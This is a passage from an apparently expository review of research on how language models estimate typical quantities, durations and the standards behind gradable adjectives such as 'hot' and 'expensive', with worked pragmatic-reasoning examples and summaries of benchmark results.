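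The answer options also put the models at a disadvantage for rare characteristics. If the true rate is 1% in every group, a model that chooses "0%" scores 0 because that is also the uninformed guess. If it chooses "0%–5%", the researchers record 2.5%, which is further from the truth and also scores 0. The strategy of giving everyone the overall rate avoided this problem by using the exact figure. The answer options might help explain why web access made no difference on 11 tasks where GPT-4.1 had scored 0, though failing to find or use the right statistics could also explain it.

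Further training on samples from the survey data helped only a little, and instruction tuning made no consistent difference. The models did best on arrests, census data, college degrees and occupations. The agencies publish detailed statistics on their websites for three of these four, but Plečko and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised them.

None of this tests objects directly, but the same difficulty probably applies to them. A vet needs to know the typical weight of a six-month-old spaniel, which is much harder to find in text than the typical weight of a dog.

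### How long things take

Reporting bias affects durations too. People rarely have a reason to mention that lunch took half an hour, but they do mention that a strike lasted two days. A program that collects explicit durations from text will therefore learn more about how long strikes last than about how long lunches last.

The standard test for this knowledge is MC-TACO, which Ben Zhou and colleagues introduced in *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"* (2019). It covers five kinds of common sense about time, including how long events last, how often they happen and at what time of day. Each question comes with a short text and several candidate answers, and the model must decide which are plausible. For a question about how long music plays in a film, for example, minutes are plausible and years are not. Under the strictest measure, exact match, a model gets credit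 for a question only if it judges every candidate correctly.

Virgo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *AcTED*, tried to infer the typical durations of everyday events from sentences that don't state them. They first trained a language model on the duration questions in MC-TACO. They then collected 50 Wikipedia sentences mentioning each of many events, such as playing music, and had the model judge which units of time, from seconds to decades, were plausible in each sentence. They took the unit chosen most often as the event's typical duration, which could be right even though individual judgements were often wrong.

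Many events had two typical durations. Playing golf takes hours as a single round and years as a hobby, and taking a course takes hours or months. An average of the two would describe neither. When Virgo and colleagues showed a sample of the results to crowd workers, a majority accepted 93% of the durations for single occasions and 77% of those for habits.

They then trained new models on the single-occasion durations. Training on 1,000 events raised RoBERTa-large's exact match on MC-TACO's duration questions from 40% to 49%. BERT, a smaller model, scored 38% after training on 400 events. An earlier BERT model trained on 1.5 million examples with explicit durations had scored 35%, which fits the idea that stated durations are a poor guide to ordinary ones. But another BERT model, trained on 31,000 automatically collected examples, had scored 40%, so the source of the data can't be all that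 matters.

Voting corrects errors that vary from sentence to sentence, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model always predicted that lunch lasts for hours, a vote over 50 sentences about lunch would give the same wrong answer. The method is also imprecise, because it learns the unit but not the number. To make training examples, the researchers combined each unit with a random number, so a round of golf could be given as 2 hours or 22 hours. They acknowledge this and suggest using neighbouring units to narrow the range.

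In *TComQA*, Nair, Sankar and Pal (2025) had language models write questions about time from chat summaries and news articles and then answer them, producing a dataset of about 17,000 questions and answers. Crowd workers judged 23 of 30 sampled duration answers (77%) to be valid.

Nair and colleagues report that training on this dataset helped Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model more than training on MC-TACO did. Their evidence is that the wording of its duration answers became more like that of the reference answers, with a similarity score of 0.52 against 0.37. But experts judged 87% of its answers correct, against 90% for the model trained on MC-TACO, a difference of one answer out of 30. The new data seem to have changed how the model phrased its answers without improving its knowledge of durations.

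Llama 2 scored 90% in the experts' judgement, far above the 57% for BERT and the 37% for NumBERT, the version of BERT that Zhang and colleagues had designed to handle numbers better. Llama 2 is much larger and can write answers of any length, while the other two had to fill a fixed number of gaps. Since Llama 2 dates from 2023, a current assistant would probably do at least as well on questions like these. It would be harder to give a duration in minutes instead of a plausible unit, and to say how much longer some lunches take than others.

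### Numbers that aren't meant literally

Knowing what is typical also helps people understand what others mean. If a friend complains that a kettle cost $10,000, most listeners will conclude that it cost more than the friend wanted to pay, because they know kettles cost far less than that. If the friend said the same about a car, they might mean it literally.

Justine Kao and colleagues studied such remarks in *Nonliteral Understanding of Number Words* (2014), using the prices of kettles, watches and laptops. They found that when a stated price is very improbable for the object, people interpret it as an exaggeration and infer that the speaker is annoyed about the price. People are also more likely to treat a round number such as "$1,000" as approximate than a precise one such as "$1,001".

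Kao and colleagues explained both effects with a model of a listener who considers why a speaker would choose those words. In simplified form,

P(price | words) ∝ P(price) × P(speaker chooses these words | price)

Suppose one kettle in a million costs $10,000, and its buyer would certainly say so. Suppose also that one kettle in ten is expensive enough to annoy its buyer, and that one annoyed buyer in a thousand would exaggerate the price to $10,000. Then one buyer in a million would say "$10,000" literally and one in ten thousand would say it as an exaggeration, so a buyer who says it is 100 times more likely to be exaggerating. The calculation requires a good idea of what kettles cost and an understanding of how people talk.

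This makes the task a useful test of whether language models use what they know about prices. In *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) compared models with people and tested the parts of this reasoning separately. The models interpreted the numbers very differently from people, and the researchers traced the difference to the models' reasoning. The models' expectations about prices were good enough, but the models didn't combine these expectations with the speaker's likely intentions as people do.

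*CogGym* (2026), a collection of tests that compare people and models, includes a version of this task with newer models. In it, Fred has bought a new laptop, a friend asks whether it was expensive, and Fred replies, "It cost $51." People and models rated the probability that the laptop cost each of ten prices between $50 and $10,001. The 66 people gave $51 a probability of only about 19% on average and spread most of the rest over prices up to about $1,000. Google's Gemini gave $51 a probability of 100% every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave it about 80% on average. Anthropic's Opus gave it 90% to 95% in five runs and rated all ten prices equally likely in the other five.

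The literal answer is easier to defend here than for the $10,000 kettle. People who give a number as precise as $51 usually mean it exactly, and it is hard to see why Fred would understate the price so much. But a new laptop for $51 is very unusual, so the estimate should leave some chance that Fred was joking or misspoke, and Gemini's 100% leaves none. GPT-5.2's explanation included the fact that Fred had stated the price explicitly, but not what new laptops normally cost.

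## What "hot" and "large" are measured against

If Fred had said only that his new laptop was expensive, his friend would have had to estimate the price from the adjective alone. Linguists usually analyse a sentence like this as a comparison with a number that the speaker leaves out:

"x is hot" is true if temperature(x) ≥ θ

Here temperature(x) is the temperature of x, and θ is the standard. "Expensive" works the same way, with price in place of temperature. Some phrases supply the standard. In "hotter than the bath", the standard is the temperature of the bath, and in "too hot to touch", it is the highest temperature a hand can bear. With plain "hot", listeners must infer the standard from context.

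Context rarely sets an exact cutoff for words like "hot" and "large". Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention*, describe a customer in a garden shop choosing from poles labelled with lengths from 1 to 3 metres, in steps of a centimetre. The customer would call some poles long and others not long, but would hesitate over those in between, even though every length is on the label. The customer would not hesitate over which poles are "longer than this knife" after learning the knife's length.

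### Relative and absolute adjectives

For some adjectives, the scale itself provides a standard. Strictly speaking, a glass is full when it can hold no more, and a nail is bent if it has any bend at all. Kennedy and McNally's *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* calls these standards absolute, and calls standards that depend on context, like the one for "tall", relative. Absolute adjectives have closed scales, with a highest or lowest point that can serve as the standard, while relative adjectives have open scales, which lack such a point.

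Adverbs help to tell relative adjectives from absolute ones. "Completely full" and "slightly bent" sound natural, but "completely tall" doesn't. "Completely hot" and "completely expensive" are just as odd, so "hot" and "expensive" are relative, like "large", "heavy" and "long".

"Slightly hot", a rating in Tochihara's bath experiment, need not be an exception, because it can mean a little hotter than is comfortable. The limit of comfort then acts as the lowest point. Xiang and colleagues point out that "slightly long" can similarly mean "slightly too long".

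Absolute adjectives such as "empty" also have looser uses. A theatre owner complaining to a band's manager might call the theatre empty when a few people were in it, but shouldn't say so to a detective asking whether a murder suspect was in the audience.

### Working out the standard

Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed that listeners find the standard by considering why a speaker would bother to use the adjective. Their account resembles Kao and colleagues' explanation of exaggerated prices, and it has three parts. For the remark "It's warm", it begins with an imaginary literal listener who already knows the standard. This listener rules out every temperature below it and scales up the probabilities of the rest:

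L₀(x | "warm", θ) = P(x) / P(θ or above), if x ≥ θ, and otherwise 0

P(x) is the probability of temperature x in the comparison class, and P(θ or above) is the probability that a day in that class reaches the standard, θ.

Next comes a speaker, who knows the temperature and the standard and chooses between saying "It's warm" and saying nothing:

S("warm" | x, θ) ∝ exp(λ × [log L₀(x | "warm", θ) − cost])

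The speaker prefers whichever option gives the literal listener a better idea of the actual temperature, weighed against the effort of speaking. Staying silent takes no effort and leaves the listener with P(x). The parameter λ (lambda) sets how consistently the speaker picks the better option.

Real listeners know neither the temperature nor the standard, so they infer both together:

L₁(x, θ | "warm") ∝ S("warm" | x, θ) × P(x) × P(θ)

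P(θ) is the probability of each standard before anyone speaks. Lassiter and Goodman make it the same for every standard, so the rest of the formula determines which standards are more probable. If the standard were very low, "warm" would be true of nearly every day and would tell the listener little. If it were very high, speakers could rarely use the word. The most probable standards therefore lie in between, somewhat above the typical value.

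### "Warm" in winter and in summer

Suppose a winter day can be −5, 0, 5, 10 or 15 °C, with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. Summer days follow the same pattern but are 15 degrees warmer, so the typical summer day is 20 °C. Let λ be 3 and the cost be 1.

Suppose a winter day is 10 °C and the standard for "warm" is also 10 °C. Since 30% of winter days are at least that warm, hearing "warm" raises the literal listener's probability for 10 °C from 0.2 to 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. Saying "warm" then has a weight of 0.67³ × e⁻³, or about 0.015, and silence has a weight of 0.2³, or 0.008, so the speaker says "warm" with probability 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.008), or about 65%. If the standard were 0 °C, "warm" would raise the listener's probability only to 0.22, and the speaker would say it about 6% of the time.

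Repeating the calculation for each standard gives this table. For a given standard, the speaker's probability is the same on every day that reaches it.

| Standard in winter | Standard in summer | Days that reach it | Speaker says "warm" on such a day | Listener's probability for this standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 °C | 10 °C | 100% | 5% | 10% |
| 0 °C | 15 °C | 90% | 6% | 12% |
| 5 °C | 20 °C | 70% | 13% | 18% |
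| 10 °C | 25 °C | 30% | 65% | 40% |
| 15 °C | 30 °C | 10% | 98% | 20% |

The listener gets the last column by multiplying the two columns before it and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. The most probable standard is 10 °C in winter and 25 °C in summer. A day at 10 °C counts as warm if the standard is 10 °C or lower, which has a probability of 80% in winter and 10% in summer. The remark also raises the listener's estimate of the temperature from an average of 5 °C to about 10 °C in winter, and from 20 °C to about 25 °C in summer.

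The account predicts the direction of the shift more firmly than the exact standard, which depends on the unknown cost of saying "It's warm". If that cost were 2 instead of 1, the most probable standard in winter would be 15 °C.

### When nobody states the comparison class

People who say "It's warm" seldom add what they are comparing the day with. Tessler and Goodman (2022), in *Warm (for Winter)*, observe that a day at 24 °C is warm and a day at 10 °C isn't, unless the speaker means warm for winter. They propose that listeners also infer the comparison class from what would be worth saying. In simplified form,

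P(class | words) ∝ P(speaker says the words | class) × P(class)

where P(class) is how likely speakers are to have that class in mind before the listener hears the adjective.

Suppose someone makes a remark about the weather on a winter day, and could be comparing it with other winter days or with the whole year. If the invented winter and summer above each make up half the year, the most probable standard for "warm" over the whole year is 20 °C. "Cold" works in the opposite direction. Its most probable standard is 0 °C or below for winter, and 5 °C or below for the whole year. Treating these standards as exact gives the share of winter days on which each remark would be true:

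| Remark | Compared with winter | Compared with the whole year |
|---|---|---|
| "It's warm" | 30% | 0% |
| "It's cold" | 30% | 70% |

A listener who hears "It's warm" can conclude that the speaker means warm for winter, because no winter day in the example is warm for the year. "It's cold" more probably means cold for the year, with a probability of 70% if both meanings were equally likely beforehand.

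Tessler and Goodman tested this prediction on 750 people, using 540 combinations of a thing and an adjective. In one example, John sees a basketball player and Mary says, "They're tall." Participants then completed the sentence "They're tall relative to other …". They were more likely to write a broad class such as "people" when Mary called the player tall, and "basketball players" when she called the player short. For things at the low end of a scale, such as jockeys, the pattern reversed. For things in the middle, such as soccer players, the adjective made no clear difference.

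A listener who considered only whether the sentence was true should do the opposite and favour basketball players as the class, because tall people are more common among them. The results are therefore good evidence that people also consider the speaker's reasons for saying it.

But knowledge of heights and temperatures explained only about 14% of the differences between items when Tessler and Goodman treated all classes as equally likely beforehand. This rose to 71% when they added a preference for basic-level categories, the ones people normally use to name things, such as "dog" rather than "Great Dane" or "animal". Adding how often each name occurs in text raised it to 77%. For example, people compared trucks with other trucks but tended to compare smart cars with vehicles in general, and "trucks" is a much more common word than "smart cars". Much of the choice of class seems to depend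 on how people usually name things, which can be learned more directly from text than temperatures can.

### Surroundings and sentence structure

The standard also depends on the objects in view. Barner and Snedeker (2008), in *Compositionality and Statistics in Adjective Acquisition*, showed four-year-olds nine invented objects called "pimwits", from 1 to 9 inches high, and asked for the tall and the short ones. When the researchers added four taller or four shorter pimwits, the children's judgments shifted. The children can't have learned a standard for pimwits in advance, so they must have worked it out from the pimwits they were shown. Tessler and Goodman cite the same study as evidence that objects with another name don't affect what counts as a tall pimwit.

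Tessler, Tsvilodub and colleagues argue in *Informational goals, sentence structure, and comparison class inference* that whether a Great Dane described as "big" is big for a Great Dane depends on why the speaker used the noun. In "That Great Dane is big", the noun helps the listener find the right dog, so it is weak evidence of what the dog is being compared with. In "That's a big Great Dane", the listener already knows which dog the speaker means, so the noun is more likely to give the comparison class, the group the dog is judged against.

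In the first experiment, people rated two descriptions of an ordinary-sized Great Dane among dogs of other breeds. They rated "That's a big Great Dane" much lower than "That Great Dane is big", presumably because the dog wasn't big for its breed. In the second experiment, people filled in the missing noun, and wrote "dog" more often in "That's a big …" than in "That … is big".

A third experiment asked 200 people what the speaker was comparing the animal or plant with. The surroundings had a large effect. People took the same sentence to mean "big for a dog" more often when the dog appeared among dogs of various breeds than among Great Danes. The position of the noun had the predicted effect, but the evidence was only just strong enough to rule out no effect. When the dog appeared among various breeds, most people took even "That's a big Great Dane" to mean big for a dog. Knowledge of dogs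 and the sight of other breeds can therefore easily outweigh sentence structure.

### How well the account fits people's judgments

Xiang and colleagues tested Lassiter and Goodman's account on 48 sets of five pictures, such as candles of increasing height. One group of 97 people chose the "most likely" picture in each set, which gave an estimate of P(x). A second group read a sentence such as "It is tall" and ticked every picture it described. A third group read that someone had seen a tall candle, and they guessed which of the five it was.

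The second group's answers show where people place the standard, and the third group's show what the adjective communicates. The researchers predicted the second group's answers by adding up the probabilities of all standards at or below each height, the same calculation that gave 80% for a winter day at 10 °C. The table gives R², the share of the variation in people's answers that the account explained, where 1 is a perfect fit.

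| Adjectives | Whether the adjective applies | What the adjective communicates |
|---|---|---|
| Relative, such as "tall" | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Absolute with a highest point, such as "full" | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| Absolute with a lowest point, such as "bent" | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| All | 0.60 | 0.78 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that accounts of this kind are better at predicting what adjectives communicate than whether people consider a sentence true. The last row supports this, but for relative adjectives the account predicted truth judgments better than communication. It failed mainly on words like "full", because it allowed the standard to fall well below the top of the scale and people mostly didn't. The researchers suggest adding a convention that ties such words to the end of the scale, which "hot" and "large" don't need.

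A rival model by Ciyang Qing and Michael Franke treats standards as conventions that a community adopts because they work well on average. It fitted relative adjectives about equally well, at 0.76 and 0.78. So the good fit is evidence that standards depend on how values vary, but not that listeners recalculate them in each conversation.

The results also depend on how the researchers estimated P(x). When people used a slider to rate how likely each picture was, they gave nearly the same rating to all five pictures in a set. With these ratings, neither model could predict the differences between types of adjective. The relative adjectives also all described visible size or shape, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about "hot" or "expensive".

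### Standards or typical examples

People might compare a day with a typical warm day and a typical cold one and choose the closer match, without using a standard at all. *Comparing the Threshold and Prototype Model for Gradable Adjectives* (Johnson, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 98 people and four scales: men's heights, people's ages, cycling speeds in London and the temperature of a London summer's day. Participants judged many values on each scale, such as a day at 15 °C. They also stated where each adjective begins to apply and which values they considered typical of it.

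In an example from Johnson and colleagues, someone considers 8, 10 and 12 °C typical of a cold summer's day, and 20, 22 and 24 °C typical of a warm one. These make nine pairs of one cold and one warm temperature. A day at 16.5 °C is closer to the warm temperature in six of them, so its degree of warmth in the prototype model is 0.67.

Both models predicted people's judgments well, and the threshold model did slightly better. Johnson and colleagues based this comparison on descriptive statistics and graphs, and say a formal test is still needed. The similarity isn't surprising, because the prototype model also uses a standard, halfway between two typical values. For example, being closer to 22 than to 10 is the same as being above 16. The experiment didn't test where people's standards come from, since both models started from values the participants had stated.

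### What shifting the standard requires

In Lassiter and Goodman's account, someone who knows only the typical value can't work out the standard, because it also depends on the spread. In the winter example, the most probable standard is 10 °C because the five temperatures are 5 degrees apart. If they were 2.5 degrees apart, with the same average and the same probabilities, the most probable standard would be 7.5 °C. A model that had the average exactly right but underestimated the spread by half would therefore be too likely to call an 8 °C day warm.

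Knowing the whole distribution isn't enough either if the model picks the wrong comparison class. In the example, a 10 °C day has an 80% probability of counting as warm for winter, but only 34% compared with the whole year. If a model answers that such a day isn't warm, it may have learned winter temperatures wrongly, or it may have learned them well but be comparing the day with the whole year. Asking whether the day is "warm for winter" removes the second possibility.

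People can do much of this without units. Tessler and Goodman asked participants whether, for example, a winter day is cold relative to other days of the year, and estimated the distributions from the answers. They didn't ask for temperatures or decibels, because few people could say how loud a diesel engine is in decibels. To call an engine loud, people only need to know roughly where it ranks among engines and how much louder it is than most. Deciding whether 27 °C is hot for July in Belfast is harder, because it also requires knowing Belfast's July temperatures in degrees.

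## Whether models move the standard with the context

Nearly all experiments on how language models use gradable adjectives give the numbers in the prompt, so they test where models place the standard, but not whether models know values such as Belfast's July temperatures.

### "Strong for a novice player"

Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, tested the word "strong" in an imaginary game of tug-of-war. Their prompt was a short computer program describing the game. It gave players' strengths a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a model for writing code, then had to translate sentences such as "Jack is strong" into a line of the program with the form

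strength(Jack) > θ

where θ is the standard. The researchers calculated how probable the model found this line with θ at 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100, which gave a distribution of possible standards. For comparison, 60 people read the same kinds of sentences and moved a slider to the strength at which each description would begin to apply.

For "Jack is strong", the model placed most of the probability above 50, and for "very strong" it shifted the probability higher. Its distributions resembled people's for every sentence that called Jack strong without using "not". It did much worse with "weak", "not weak" and "not strong". It set the standard for "weak" too high, so some players would count as weak by its standard but not by people's. Lipkin and colleagues note that children also learn words like "short" later than words like "tall".

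A second experiment added comparison classes by giving the program three leagues, with mean strengths of 30 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 70 for professionals. The sentences said that Jack was "very strong" or had "at least average strength" for his league. They identified the league directly ("beginner"), with a synonym ("novice") or indirectly ("someone new to the game"). The model's distribution resembled people's for 17 of the 18 sentences, and the exception combined "very strong" with an indirect description. The model therefore moved the standard with the league, and it usually identified the league even from words that were not in the program.

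This is a good result for a model of that period, but the test was lenient. Half of the 18 sentences tested only average strength, which the prompt stated. The model's distribution also counted as resembling people's if the two were closer to each other than scrambled versions would be, so a smooth curve that peaked ten points from the right place could pass. Since the program gave the mean for each league, the test didn't require knowledge of how strong novices are.

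### Long rods and short rods

*Adjective Scale Probe* (Liu, Xiang and Ding, 2023) tests the understanding of adjectives in eight ways. Three tests cover the basics: whether "gigantic" is stronger than "big", whether a rod's size reveals its quality, and whether a rod's size reveals the size of a pole. Three more cover words that change the degree: boosters such as "very", diminishers such as "relatively", and "not". The last two cover comparatives and superlatives. In each question, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first.

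The tests covered BERT and DeBERTa, a later model of a similar kind, both first trained on a large general dataset of such questions, and two versions of T0, a model trained to follow instructions. On most of the tests, the models scored lower than a program that always gave the same answer. They tended to accept that a big rod must be gigantic, and that it must be very big. They also treated "not small" as meaning "big", although a rod can be neither. They did better at recognising that a rod's size doesn't indicate its quality or anything about another object.

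A second version of the tests gave each model numerical examples, such as that a 120 cm rod is long and an 80 cm rod is short. The model then had to judge 40 sentences such as "A 110 cm rod is long", with lengths from 60 to 138 cm. Similar questions covered mass, price and temperature. People accepted "long" for everything above 120 cm, and more and more often as the length rose from 100 to 120 cm. The models mostly accepted it only for exactly 120 cm, even though a 130 cm rod must be long if a 120 cm rod is.

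Liu and colleagues then trained BERT and DeBERTa on 6,000 examples from the three basic tests, which improved the models' performance considerably. The models almost always identified the stronger of two adjectives, even for adjectives missing from those examples. In the version with numbers, DeBERTa's answers now resembled people's. Its acceptance of "long" rose gradually between 80 and 120 cm, a range the training examples had left out. The larger DeBERTa also responded to "very", "relatively" and "not" much as people do, although none of these tests had been part of the training. BERT generalised less well than DeBERTa.

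### Latent knowledge or new learning?

Liu and colleagues think the models had probably learned about degrees from text and needed the extra examples to learn how to apply that knowledge. The alternative is that the examples taught them something new.

A program that has learned to answer "no" below 80 cm and "yes" above 120 cm has to change its answer somewhere in between, and many will do so gradually, so the gradual rise over that range doesn't help decide this. The results for new adjectives are better evidence, since training on "big" and "gigantic" can't teach a model that "scalding" is stronger than "warm". It could still teach a shortcut, such as treating the rarer word as the stronger one. Liu and colleagues ran control experiments and concluded that shortcuts of this general kind were not responsible.

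The best evidence for latent knowledge comes from the tests of "very". The 6,000 examples contained no tests of boosters, so DeBERTa must have learned from its earlier training that "very long" requires a greater length than "long". BERT improved less after training on the same examples, which also suggests that they were not enough on their own. But DeBERTa's knowledge was hard to elicit. In the version without numbers, even the newly trained models failed the tests that their new training had not covered, including the one on whether a big rod must be very big.

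Whatever DeBERTa knew about "very", the experiment can't show that it already had a standard for "long", because the prompt supplied one by describing a 120 cm rod as long.

Other evidence suggests that models learn from text which adjectives belong on the same scale. In *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity*, Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) had models complete phrases such as "warm, if not …". At least one of GPT-4's five suggestions was another word from the same scale in 27% to 54% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 8% to 37% for suggestions based on counts of word sequences. The models also had information about which adjectives were stronger, but they were poor at predicting what listeners infer from the weaker word. For example, people tend to take "likely" to mean "not certain", but don't usually take "good"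 to mean "not excellent".

### "Very", "relatively" and "slightly"

The models in the *Adjective Scale Probe* were small even by 2023 standards. In *MASP*, Gao, Ding and Liu (2025) gave the version with numbers to 11 newer models, including GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, in English and Chinese. They told the models, for example, that a 120 cm plant is tall and an 80 cm plant is short, and asked whether plants of various heights were tall, very tall or slightly tall. They compared the models' answers with those of 40 people in English and 80 in Chinese.

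The table gives the correlation between how often a model accepted each value and how often people did, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Language | Adjective alone | "Very" | "Relatively" | "Slightly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | English | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | Chinese | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Chinese | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
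| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

Fairly small differences in the standard can produce the lower correlations in the table. For example, if people accepted every height of 110 cm or more and a model accepted only heights of 120 cm or more, the correlation would be about 0.75.

Most of the models raised the standard for "very" and "extremely", as people do. They had more trouble with words that weaken an adjective. People applied "relatively tall" mainly to plants of around 110 cm and less often to taller ones, whereas the models accepted it more often as height increased. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a failure to understand such words.

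However, the models and the people did different tasks. People filled in a lower and an upper limit for the height of a "relatively tall" plant, which prompted them to think of a maximum. The models judged one height at a time and decided whether the sentence followed from the information given. A very tall plant is arguably also "relatively tall" in a strict sense, even though people wouldn't normally describe it that way. Asking people the same yes-or-no questions would show how much of the difference is due to the task.

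Gao and colleagues are also inconsistent about negation. They list it as a failure in their summary, but report in their results that the models correctly distinguish "not very tall" from "very not tall". They had no human answers for these phrases, so neither claim is based on a comparison with people.

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested how a model acts on such words. Tabach asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to increase the share of working time that staff spend on innovation, using one of ten words from "slightly" to "drastically" in each request. When the prompt didn't give the current share, the model set the share at 50% for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", and at 70% for "drastically".

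When the prompt did give the current share, that share explained about ten times as much of the variation in the new share as the word did (0.782 against 0.079 on a scale from 0 to 1). This is weak evidence that the model neglected the word, because the starting shares ranged from 0% to 89%. Someone who always added 2 points for "slightly" and 20 for "drastically" would also give new shares that depended mostly on the starting share. At starting shares of 25% or less, the word mattered more than the starting share. The model failed more clearly at a starting share of 75%, where its typical answer was 80% for each of the ten words, although it could have gone higher. Tabach had no human answers for comparison and tested only one model.

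### "Many" and "few"

The standard for "many" and "few" also depends on context. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Models of Distributional Semantics?*, asked 15 models and several hundred people questions such as whether many balls are yellow if 234 out of 500 are. The totals ranged from 10 to 1,000. People's standard for "many" stayed at roughly the same proportion whatever the total, but many of the models accepted a smaller proportion when the total was larger. These models may have been responding partly to the count itself, since a count such as 200 can seem large regardless of the total.

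Zhang and colleagues' main conclusion is that models match people better on exact phrases such as "more than half" than on vague words such as "many". Their reported averages support this for the three GPT models, whose standards differed from people's by 7 percentage points for "more than half" and 16 for "many". They don't support it for the open instruction-tuned models, which differed by 31 points for "more than half" and 16 for "many".

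### Learning "big" from pictures

Before researchers tested adjectives in large text-trained models, Pezzelle and Fernández (2019), in *Is the Red Square Big?*, tried to teach "big" and "small" to models that looked at pictures. Each picture in their MALeViC datasets shows five to nine coloured shapes, and the model decides whether a sentence such as "The red circle is a big object" is true. The standard depends on the other shapes:

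standard = largest − k × (largest − smallest)

where k averages 0.29, a value taken from an earlier study of how people use "tall". If the areas range from 30 to 120, the standard is 120 − 0.29 × 90, or about 94. If the largest shape has an area of only 80, the standard falls to 65.5, so a shape with an area of 70 is small in the first picture and big in the second.

The best two of the three models learned to do this with about 94% accuracy. They still scored about 87% when the sentences never mentioned the largest or smallest shape in the picture, so they hadn't simply learned to recognise extremes. Judging whether a rectangle was big compared only with the other rectangles was harder. The best model averaged 88% on such sentences, but only 65% when they never mentioned the largest or smallest rectangle.

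Another experiment tested whether the models could combine the adjectives freely with nouns. During training, circles and rectangles appeared only in sentences with "big", and squares and triangles only in sentences with "small". The best model scored 85% on these combinations but only 15%, far below chance, on new ones such as "small circle". It seems to have learned to answer "true" for any large enough circle, regardless of the adjective.

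Pezzelle and Fernández contrast this with the four-year-olds who picked out the tall pimwits. The comparison is a little unfair. In training, the noun alone always determined whether the sentence said "big" or "small", so the models had no need to use the adjective. They also had no earlier training on English, whereas a text-trained model has been trained on many mentions of small circles and big ones.

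### "Early winter" on a scale from hot to cold

No published test appears to measure where models from 2025 or 2026 place the start of "hot", "large" or "expensive" in several comparison classes without giving the models the values. The closest is *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025), which is based on a party game. One player sees a number from 0 to 100 on a scale between two opposites and gives a clue, and the other player guesses the number. The researchers used 50 pairs of opposites, including hot/cold and cheap/expensive, and collected 40 human guesses for each of 100 clues.

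In one example, the clue for the number 70 on a scale from 0 (hot) to 100 (cold) was "early winter", and people guessed 76 on average. The largest models guessed almost as accurately as people. In most model families, the best model's guesses correlated with people's average guesses at more than 0.9. However, the models' guesses varied less than people's, much like the models' answers about everyday quantities.

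A model can do well in this game without knowing any temperatures. It has to know that early winter is fairly cold, but it could learn that from the adjectives people use to describe winter. The scale also has no units and no fixed group of things to compare each item with. The researchers point out that some people may rate an iPhone as more expensive than a Toyota, because they compare the iPhone with other phones and the Toyota with other cars. A model that rates the Toyota higher might know both prices as well as one that rates the iPhone higher.

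The models were less successful at giving clues. For the number 60 on a scale from short to long, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B suggested "jeans", and people who saw it guessed 84 on average. Jeans are long compared with clothes in general but not compared with other trousers, which may explain the misunderstanding. A person's clue for the same number, "Hollywood movie", led to an average guess of 59. Across all 100 problems, people's guesses were off by about 15 points with Qwen's clues and 9 points with human ones. When the researchers had Qwen generate several clues and choose one by predicting how a listener would interpret each, the error fell to about 12 points.

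### Three causes of failure

Suppose people in Belfast call a July afternoon "hot" from 23 °C, but a model calls it "hot" only from 27 °C. The model could have gone wrong in three ways.

A model may have the wrong values. If it overestimates the usual temperature of July afternoons in Belfast by four degrees, it will set the standard for "hot" too high even if it has the meaning of the word exactly right. A wrong estimate of how much those temperatures vary would also shift the standard.

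The model may have used the wrong comparison class. For example, it may have learned Belfast's temperatures very well but compared the afternoon with summer afternoons across Europe instead.

A model may also place the standard wrongly within the right class. For example, it may know how warm Belfast is in July and compare an afternoon there with others, but call only the most extreme days "hot". The error code-davinci-002 made with "weak" was of this kind, since its prompt had supplied the values.

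*Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) offers a way to identify the first cause. It used published measurements of party positions in Japan and South Korea. When seven models ordered four parties, they did two and a half times as well as the best fixed answer. When they placed a single party on the same scale, they did worse than a fixed answer. Supplying the measurements made their placements nearly perfect, so the errors came from missing values rather than from misunderstanding the question.

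Supplying the values is an even more useful check for adjectives than for party positions, because a model given a list of Belfast's July temperatures still has to determine where "hot" begins. With a party's measured position, it has little to do but find that position on the scale.

### The missing test

A direct test would use several comparison classes for each adjective, chosen so that the same value falls on different sides of the standard:

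| Adjective | Comparison classes | Values to ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Hot | Baths | 30 to 50 °C |
| Hot | Cups of coffee | 40 to 85 °C |
| Hot | July afternoons in Belfast | 14 to 32 °C |
| Hot | July afternoons in Seville | 24 to 44 °C |
| Large | Adult pet cats | 2 to 10 kg |
| Large | Adult dogs | 2 to 80 kg |
| Expensive | New kettles in the UK this year | £10 to £200 |
| Expensive | New laptops in the UK this year | £150 to £3,000 |

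For each class, the model would answer five kinds of question, each in a separate conversation:

1. Values: "Out of 100 July afternoons in Belfast, how many reach 24 °C?"
2. Class: "On a July afternoon in Belfast, someone says, 'It's hot.' Hot compared with other …?"
3. Standard, with no class stated: "It's 24 °C on a July afternoon in Belfast. Is it hot?"
4. Standard, with the class stated: "Is 24 °C hot for a July afternoon in Belfast?"
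5. Standard, with the class stated and a list of typical July temperatures supplied.

Different groups of people would answer the same questions, as in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, so that estimates of the values would not influence judgments about the adjectives.

The standard is the value at which half of the answers change from "no" to "yes". Its error can be measured against the spread of the class:

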